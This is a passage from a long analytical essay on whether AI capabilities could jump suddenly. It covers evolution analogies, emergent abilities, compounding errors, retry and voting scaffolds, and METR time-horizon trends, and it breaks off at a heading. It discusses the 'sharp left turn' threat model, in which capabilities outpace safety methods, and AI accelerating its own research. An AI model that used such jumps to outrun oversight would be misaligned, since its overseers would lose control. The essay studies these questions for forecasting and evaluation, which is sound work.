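
Yudkowsky put his argument in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems safe. They were discussing takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about how suddenly this would happen. Yudkowsky's use of evolution can be set out in four steps:

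1. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and natural selection adds genes slowly, so their brains cannot differ by very many additions.
2. Humans can nevertheless do a vast range of things that chimpanzees cannot, including many that made no difference to their ancestors' survival, such as building a nuclear plant.
3. So there are designs for a mind in which a small addition brings a large and very general gain.
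4. AI developers may come across such an addition, and the systems just before it may have little effect on the world and so give little warning.

Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of humans' effect on the environment. He objects to the assumption that a system with most of the parts should have most of the impact. He points out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the same ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

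A small genetic difference can still produce a large physical one, though. The human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and tripling the size of an AI network would normally require a new pretraining run. The step from apes to humans is therefore a poor model for adding a new scaffold to an existing network. At most, it suggests that a modest change to the base model can bring a sudden gain.

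Christiano replies that evolution improves steadily at whatever it currently selects for, but can change very quickly in other respects. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes this reply at length and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. Chimpanzees are selected for finding food, mates and allies, and hardly at all for technology, science or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make them much better at the latter. Once such abilities began to improve reproductive success, selection shifted towards them and progress looked sudden. AI developers, by contrast, aim for usefulness throughout, so they will make the simple improvements along the way, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

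Yudkowsky agrees that neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be generally useful, and that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality. But he thinks the human case still tells us something about which minds are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. In his words, it shows that "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". He accuses Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and explaining away the exceptions.

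The experiment with digital organisms supports Yudkowsky in one respect, because it shows that selecting for an ability does not guarantee smooth progress towards it if the ability is all or nothing. The function EQU always appeared abruptly, even though it earned the highest reward from the start. Christiano's argument works better for usefulness, which covers thousands of tasks of different difficulty. Even if each task becomes possible suddenly, total usefulness can rise gradually, as long as the tasks don't all depend on the same missing part. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree largely about whether such a part exists.

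In 2021, Christiano also predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve in small steps until they sped up programming very significantly. Since then, they have gone from completing single lines to repairing whole projects, and companies have sold useful versions at every stage. This is evidence for his account of how AI becomes commercially useful, but it does not settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who also expected useful precursors and claimed they would not rule out a later jump.

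### Would a few simple changes have been enough?

Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims, both of which must be true for it to hold. The first is that some simple changes to chimpanzees, or other animals, would make them much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI systems. Ngo gave the first a 50% chance and the second 30%, but stressed that these numbers were very speculative. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments from evolution are a small share of the relevant considerations.

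On the first question, Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He gave a 40% chance that the main one is that advanced cultural skills are of little use to an animal with weaker general and social skills. This would make a sudden gain more likely, because culture would become valuable only after other abilities reached a certain level. A slightly better learner can also have a far richer culture. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how reliably animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes along a chain of about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before someone gets it wrong. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the chain from 10 learners to 20, and raising it to 99% gives a chain of 100.

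Ngo gave slightly more weight, 45%, to the explanation that fits Christiano best: culture would have been useful, but evolution did not select for it directly. Language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and listeners must guard against lies, so the first animal with a talent for language might gain nothing. But animals have evolved other forms of cooperation despite similar problems, often by starting among relatives, and Ngo finds it hard to see why early culture could not have evolved the same way. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general skills. That would also favour sudden gains, since a new skill could come quickly once its prerequisites existed.

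The second question is whether developers would leave a simple, powerful improvement undiscovered for long. Christiano assumes they would not. Ngo notes that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which stressed the limits of the simplest ones. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen a culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from one. Developers can only reward what they can measure, so they may train for something other than the general ability they want. They could then miss an important skill, much as evolution did.

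Such oversights matter more if computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Suppose a new method doubles what a system can do with any given amount of computation. Developers who find it when they have 10 units of computation gain the equivalent of 10 more, while those who find it when they have 1,000 gain the equivalent of 1,000 more. Ngo says insight and computation may once have been substitutes, with one making up for a lack of the other, but now seem more likely to multiply each other, as in this example. The same reasoning applies to a scaffold that nobody thinks of until the models are strong. The unused ability that builds up while people overlook a method is called an overhang.

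Progress may also be smoother in AI than in evolution. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, so one missing ability can make its other talents worthless. As Ngo notes, people can fill the gaps in an AI system. A programmer can let it write the code and check the result herself, so it becomes useful long before it can do the whole job. This reduces the jump in usefulness but not necessarily the jump in what the system can do alone, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about both.

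### Culture and the lost lifetimes

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become capable across many domains and existing safety methods stop working. The most thorough critique of the evolutionary analogy is *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), in which AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human abilities grew so fast because of a bottleneck that AI training does not have.

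An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns dies with it. Only genes reliably reach the next generation, and they change slowly. Pope estimates that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. When humans began to pass on knowledge through culture, a little of this learning started to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. With one part in a million, it would still be more than 1,000 times as fast. Pope counts one update in a brain as equal to one generation of genetic change, which is crude, but his conclusion depends only on the ratio being very large.

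AI developers put most of their computation into a single large training run, and all of it shapes the final weights, so they do not discard billions of steps of learning for each one they keep. Pope therefore sees no waste on the scale of evolution's that a simple trick could recover. He does think AI progress could accelerate sharply if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out new training data for themselves. He expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did and to leave more opportunity for experiments along the way.

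The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Mowshowitz thinks Pope's two exceptions look very much like culture. He compares AI systems that improve AI research to humans working out how to teach other humans, and AI systems that gather training data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. He also argues that evolution must count as evidence. If human civilisation had emerged slowly and steadily over millions of years, he says, people would take that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the sudden rise that happened must be a reason to expect the opposite. Pope replied in a comment on the post that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood him.

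Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence about AI for someone who knows only that it was sudden. But the more we know about its cause, the less we need to rely on its suddenness, because we can check directly whether AI has the same cause. Pope's conclusion holds if we understand what happened to humans and if the mechanism is absent from AI. The first condition is the weak one, because other animals also pass on learned behaviour. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and meerkats teach their pups to handle scorpions, yet neither species has built a civilisation. Something else must have changed in humans. The candidates include language, larger groups, cooking and a less aggressive temperament, but scientists have not agreed on the main cause.

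The second condition holds for training but less well for use. Whatever a model works out during a task is lost at the end unless the scaffold saves it, so AI systems do have some bottleneck of this kind. An agent that writes notes for later sessions, or stores a working program for reuse, does on a small scale what culture did for people. Pope's ratio of 100,000 is unlikely to apply here, because a single session involves far less computation than pretraining, whereas an animal's lifetime of learning vastly outweighs one step of evolution.

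Culture is also a better precedent for capability gains on a fixed model than the step from apes to humans. Pope himself notes that the human brain changed very little while culture took people's abilities far beyond their ancestors'. Writing, arithmetic and laboratories were added while the brain stayed nearly constant, but using them requires the right kind of brain. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee called Nim raised among people and taught about 125 signs, but he concluded that Nim never learned to combine them into sentences.

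Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that the evolution of humans is not a great analogy for the development of advanced AI. *A lens on the sharp left turn* describes his alternative, in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up the first humans, leaves for 100,000 years, and returns to find humans with the same brains running power stations. The comparison draws attention to how long a system learns without supervision, which matters whether or not AI training resembles evolution.

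Ev's experience raises a concern about the claim that the base sets a limit. Nim's failure suggests that the limit is real, but a test of human ability 100,000 years ago would not have shown how far away that limit was. However, the gains took thousands of generations and eventually billions of people, so they are weaker evidence that an addition can cause a sudden jump.

### The analogy part by part

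With the larger disputes set aside, the parts of the analogy can be compared directly. Gerhart and Kirschner's theory supplies the left-hand column.

| In evolution | In an AI system | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Core process, such as the growth of nerve fibres towards muscles | Learned skill, such as writing valid code | Further training can change the skill at any time |
| Regulatory change, which alters when and where a process operates | New prompt or scaffold | A scaffold can also bring in parts from outside, such as a search engine |
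| Exploratory process, which keeps the outcomes that meet a local need | Generating many answers and keeping one that passes a test | Someone has to supply a good test |
| Natural selection | Developers' effort and customers' choices | Developers can prepare for uses that do not exist yet |
| New core process | New pretraining run or extensive post-training | Developers do this deliberately and often |

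Core biological processes correspond quite well to a model's skills. A model that can write valid code uses the same skill to repair a login page, analyse data or control another program. A short request can trigger that skill, much as a simple signal can start the growth of a nervous system. But a prompt can also carry a lot of new information, whereas an embryo's cells cannot learn a new response from the signal that triggers them. If a developer pastes in the manual for a programming tool that appeared after pretraining, the model may be able to use it straight away.

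Regulatory change is a weaker analogy for scaffolding. A mutation that changes when a protein is made reuses what the animal already has, whereas a scaffold can give a model a tool it lacked, such as a calculator that never makes an arithmetic error. How capable an AI system can become therefore depends on which tools exist as well as on how well the model uses them.

Selection and developer effort differ mainly in foresight. Natural selection cannot favour a change on the grounds that it will be useful in a thousand generations, but a company can spend a year training a model to operate a computer before it has a product that needs the skill. Developers can also copy from competitors, as the developers of Codex did from Claude Code, while animals of different species rarely exchange genes. Both differences should make AI progress faster than evolution. They may also make it smoother, since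 companies will look for easy improvements and share them quickly. But a good idea that spreads to every scaffold within weeks could equally look like a jump.

The analogy fails most seriously at the base. Most mutations in core biological processes are lethal, but after a failed training run, developers still have the old weights and the product continues as before. They can therefore risk changing the base, and they often change everything else at the same time. A company may release a new base model, new post-training and a new scaffold on the same day, so the history of AI products is a poor test of whether upper layers can produce sudden gains by themselves. To test that, researchers have to hold the model constant and change only what surrounds it.

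Frequent replacement may also leave some of a model's abilities undiscovered. Animals have had more than 500 million years to explore what their toolkit allows, but a leading AI model may have less than a year before a stronger one replaces it. Its developer then has little reason to keep improving the scaffold around the old model. If a model's weights are openly released, thousands of people can keep building around the same network for years after its developer has moved on. Such a model is the closest thing in AI to a conserved core, although any of those people can also retrain it.

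## What counts as a jump, and how reliable steps produce one

Suppose the agent that repairs login pages completes 37% of a set of 100-step repairs in March and 90% in April. Its customers would call that a jump. An engineer who counts individual mistakes would see the error rate fall from one per 100 steps to one per 1,000. If the error rate had also fallen tenfold the month before, then by that measure the agent improved no faster in April than in March.

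A jump is a gain on a stated measure, over a stated period, that exceeds the earlier trend by more than measurement error can explain. The gain is easiest to express in months of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure has been doubling every *d* months, a rise from *a* to *b* is worth *d* × log₂(*b*/*a*) months. On a measure that doubles every seven months, a rise from 5 to 20 is two doublings, or 14 months of progress. If that rise takes two months, the system is a year ahead of the trend.

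In a steepening trend, each doubling comes sooner than the last, but no single gain is far above the trend. Evaluators can respond to a steepening trend by testing more often, but a jump can happen entirely between two tests.

The choice of measure matters because AI ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that calling a gain a "big leap" assumes equal units of improvement, like the equal units of temperature on the Celsius scale. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but a five-point gain may reflect a large improvement at one end of the scale and almost none at the other.

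People also use "jump" to describe a change in a benchmark score, in skill, or in real-world effect. Skill here means how reliably the system does the work the benchmark tests, and effect means what changes for the people who use the system. Any of these can jump without the others. If the marking gives no credit until an answer is perfect, the score jumps even though the skill has risen steadily. The effect jumps once an agent's repairs are good enough that the maintainer stops checking them. And a system can become far better at writing code with little effect on a company that spends most of its time deciding what to build.

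### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about jumps in AI was about the difference between score and skill. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply.

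Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the measures used. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises evenly from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's sums by how far each answer was from the correct one, the sharp rise became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

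Later work supported part of the original claim. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several benchmarks, models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even when scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models that were still at chance on a task and found that improvement then began in weaker models. This shift let them predict the ability in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Some of the skill was evidently present before it appeared in the ordinary score, and a little post-training could bring it out.

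Schaeffer and colleagues gave good advice to forecasters, since a measure with partial credit often rises before the headline score does. But a user often needs the whole answer. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, so someone who needs the password will experience a real jump when a system starts to get every character right.

### Long tasks multiply small errors

The same multiplication applies to any task with many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the result, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. It succeeds half the time when *p*ⁿ = ½, which corresponds to a task length of *n* = ln(½)/ln(*p*).

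| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, the length is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The same arithmetic ruined Simon's watchmaker Tempus, because small chances of interruption compounded over a long assembly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to show that task length can keep growing exponentially while accuracy on single steps improves by less and less.

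### What retries and votes can add

A scaffold can keep errors from compounding by catching them before they affect later steps. Suppose that an agent may attempt a step up to *k* times, that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and that a checker always recognises a correct result. The agent then completes the step with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 92% chance over 50 attempts. If *p* is zero, more attempts don't help.

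On long tasks, the effect of checking depends heavily on the agent's competence. In the next table, the same scaffold checks every step of a 100-step task and allows up to three attempts at each:

| Success per attempt | Whole task, one attempt per step | Whole task, up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 0% | 0.0002% |
| 80% | practically 0% | 45% |
| 90% | 0.003% | 90% |
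| 95% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 99% | 37% | 99.99% |

Base-level competence acts here as a threshold as well as a ceiling. The agent that succeeds half the time at each step gains almost nothing from the scaffold, while the one at 90% goes from near-certain failure to near-certain success on the task with its weights unchanged. A new model can also produce a jump, since a scaffold that was useless with an agent at 50% would work at once with a model at 90%. More attempts per step lower the threshold. With ten attempts, the agent at 50% would complete 91% of the tasks.

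These figures assume a perfect checker. A more realistic one accepts every correct result but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted result is correct with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For the agent with *p* = 5%, a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten gives 34%, however many attempts the scaffold allows. Programming suits retries because tests can be quite strict. Some attacks suit them even better because the attacker can tell for certain when one has worked, as when a lock opens.

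Without a checker, a scaffold can collect several answers and take the majority. If there are two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Accuracy rises from 60% to 64.8%, but falls from 40% to 35.2%. With 101 votes, 60% becomes about 98% and 40% becomes about 2%. Voting therefore requires a much higher starting accuracy than checked retries. Unless the right answer is already the most common one, more votes make the system more likely to be wrong.

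### When errors are not independent

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues tested whether that chance stays constant on a task that needs little thought. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

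Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the prompt grew longer and partly because it contained the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by rewriting the history in the prompt. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn dropped steadily as the researchers inserted more wrong totals, and larger models were no less vulnerable. A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

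The weakness can be fixed. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Deleting old turns from the prompt helped models without that training considerably, and a scaffold can do this without changing the weights. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well, because some filled their context windows with the checking and others made new arithmetic mistakes.

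Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,750 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 one in 1,900, so both would score over 99.9% on single additions and look equally good. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, failed at four additions, while R1, the version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason, managed more than 100. This is a very large gain on a fixed base model, although the task is very narrow.

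Repeated attempts are not independent either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. It solved about a third of the tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task. If each run had been an independent coin toss, the agent would have solved about 98% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only about two-thirds. It might have solved some of the others in a thousand attempts, but a few retries add far less than the formula predicts when the same tasks keep failing.

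### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the arithmetic with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *D* disks needs at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models could write out the solution for five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, but failed as the number of disks grew. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason at length.

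MAKER works as follows:

1. The scaffold splits the task into single moves and makes a separate call to the model for each.
2. Each call receives only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
3. The scaffold discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format.
4. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and then passes the resulting position to the next call.

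If a correct answer with probability *p* competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). With one error in 1,000, a lead of two votes would bring the system through all the moves about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues chose three. Their formulas also show how the price of success depends on the model:

| Success per move | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
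|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |
| 50% or less | none is enough | – |

The number of votes needed rises slowly at first, then without limit as *p* approaches one half. The one-half threshold assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If they are spread over many answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer is more popular.

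Independent errors mattered here too. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When Meyerson and colleagues kept the long and badly formatted answers, far more moves got two wrong votes in a row than expected by chance. Discarding those answers removed many of the shared errors, though one move still took 18 rounds.

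Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting barely helped in their addition task. Voting probably worked better in MAKER because the model had a clean prompt and some room to reason. In the addition task, the model answered directly and every vote was based on the same history, including its mistakes, so the votes were likely to be wrong together.

MAKER is a jump on a fixed model by the definition above, from a few hundred moves to over a million. The gain in useful ability is much smaller. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly. They gave the model the strategy in advance, and the puzzle divides into identical small steps with one right answer each. They also calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each call performs. Much real work does not come in such small pieces, and someone has to find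 the right division first. Under these conditions, the experiment shows how much a scaffold can extend what a model can do when its individual steps are already reliable.

### Gains in the currency of training

A common unit is needed to compare a scaffold that adds eight points on a mathematics test with one that doubles the length of programming task a model can complete. Davidson and colleagues use compute-equivalent gain. When an enhancement is added to a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, the gain is *C*′/*C*, where *C*′ is the estimated amount of training computation a plain model would need to perform equally well.

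One of their conversions uses an experiment with GPT-3 on school mathematics problems. A model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to recognise correct reasoning, chose the one it rated highest. This amounts to retrying with an imperfect checker. With the checker, a GPT-3 model with about 6.7 billion weights outperformed one with 175 billion weights and no checker. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model had used about 26 times as much training computation. The gain from adding the checker was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 26 times. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the original training computation, but producing each answer took 200 times as much computation as before.

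Davidson and colleagues interpolate when no such pair of models exists. In another mathematics experiment, a better way of training the checker added 8 percentage points, while 200 times more pretraining added 20. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the better checker gives the same gain as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more pretraining.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and several were above 20:

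| Enhancement | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per use | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | School mathematics | about 9 | 10 times | Fixed-model |
| Agent that searches among possible programs | Short programming problems | over 10 | 80 times | Fixed-model |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Factual questions, arithmetic, dates | over 20 | unchanged | Fixed-base |
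| The same tools | Translation | about 1 (no gain) | unchanged | Fixed-base |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings | Following instructions | over 3,900 | unchanged | Fixed-base |

Davidson and colleagues explain why their figures are rough. They ran no experiments themselves. Some comparisons involve models from different families, and others involve large models that had trained on too little text for their size, which makes the enhancement look better. When they used newer models to recalculate the gain from step-by-step reasoning, it was much smaller. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their methods do best.

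The unit is unreliable where extra training hardly helps. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on difficult mathematics, the interpolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues thought implausible. The figure was so large mostly because the larger plain model had improved so little. The unit can't be applied at all to scaffolds that add an entirely new ability, as many agents do, because no amount of pretraining lets a bare model run a program or browse the web.

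In the survey, larger models often benefited more from an enhancement, and small ones sometimes could not use it. The smallest models, for example, struggled to learn to use tools. A threshold would produce this pattern. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that the benefits of several enhancements would not simply multiply, but they had too little data to say whether the combined benefit has a ceiling.

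### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures task length in human working time instead of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

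A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. It does not cover everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people it times are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Each task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so MAKER's puzzle would not have a long horizon merely because it has a million moves.

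In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026.

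### Jumps or a steepening trend

The record since 2019 looks more like a steepening trend than a series of jumps. METR (2026) recalculated the long-run doubling time in January with a larger set of tasks and got 196 days, the same as before, although a straight line fitted the data slightly less well. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the rate for individual years:

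| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's November 2026 report | about 110 days | 10 times |

The rows use different task sets and calculations, so only the overall direction is reliable. Greenblatt had thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring a sudden advance in 2025, with eight-hour horizons by August. Progress sped up, but he saw no very large jumps.

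Individual models sometimes seem to jump ahead of the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, Claude Opus 4.5 with a time horizon of about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 with one of about 12. At a doubling time of seven months, that increase is almost nine months of progress. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The data are therefore consistent with either a slight slowdown or a jump, since the model would be about two months behind the trend at 5.3 hours and about two years ahead at 66.

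In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to her original guess, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were harder.

The trend is more robust than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. Such an error would shift all models together, so it would not create a false jump, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who treats a particular number of hours as a danger threshold.

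The reason the trend steepened is less clear. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, links the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizeable share of compute. If that is right, part of the acceleration is a one-time gain on a fixed base model. The November figure is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not started by then.

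AI systems may also be speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), and it put the acceleration in capabilities at roughly 1.3- to 3-fold (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

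A smooth average can hide sudden changes on individual tasks. The horizon summarises performance on more than a hundred tasks, and an agent may go from never solving one of them to always solving it between two releases. As Christiano argued about usefulness, many small jumps at different times add up to a steady rise. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that ability on one particular dangerous task will improve gradually.

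Real-world effects have lagged behind the scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that the research group Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own capabilities index. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

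Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. They are estimates converted from scores on a capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a gap of this size is plausible if real work contains many steps that nobody can check automatically, because retries help least on those steps.

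None of these trends isolates a scaffold's contribution. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model before measuring its horizon, and it has compared scaffolds on the same model only in separate experiments. Successive points on its chart therefore differ in pretraining, post-training and often scaffold, and a steeper line could come from any of these differences.

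## How much a scaffold adds when the model stays fixed

Researchers measure what a scaffold contributes by running the same weights on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds and comparing the scores. These experiments bear on the third premise, that changes to the upper layers can bring large gains while the base stays fixed. Their results range from no measurable difference to a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

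### Two tests by METR

In March 2024, METR compared the effects of post-training and scaffolding on OpenAI's GPT-4. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service or answering a question that required a web search. The first scaffold had only tools for running shell commands and Python code. With it, the base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%.

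METR then kept the June version and built better scaffolds around it. The most elaborate one let the model browse the web and edit files. At every step the model proposed eight possible actions, and a copy of the model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked one. The score rose to 38%. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the increase is not statistically significant. Some of it may also come from fine-tuning, which changed the weights of the copy that picked the actions. Post-training, by comparison, had made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold.

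METR cautioned that the 5% may be too low, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It had also favoured tasks of a difficulty that would separate its agents, which exaggerates every gap between them. But it had left out many known techniques and expected that substantial room for improvement remained. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a scaffold can lower a score as well as raise it.

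Anthropic and OpenAI had put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex by 2026, and some readers doubted METR's time horizons because METR measured them in plainer scaffolds. In February 2026, METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds. METR's scaffold for Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Its scaffold for GPT-5 was Triframe, in which copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before the scaffold carries one out.

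METR resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Claude Code's time horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled its token budget, so the original limit probably wasn't holding it back.

The two products may have been at a disadvantage, since companies build them for people who check on the work, and METR's tasks have no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help. METR also thinks a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better, though it doubts that the time horizon would have more than doubled.

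### Gaps of 30 points

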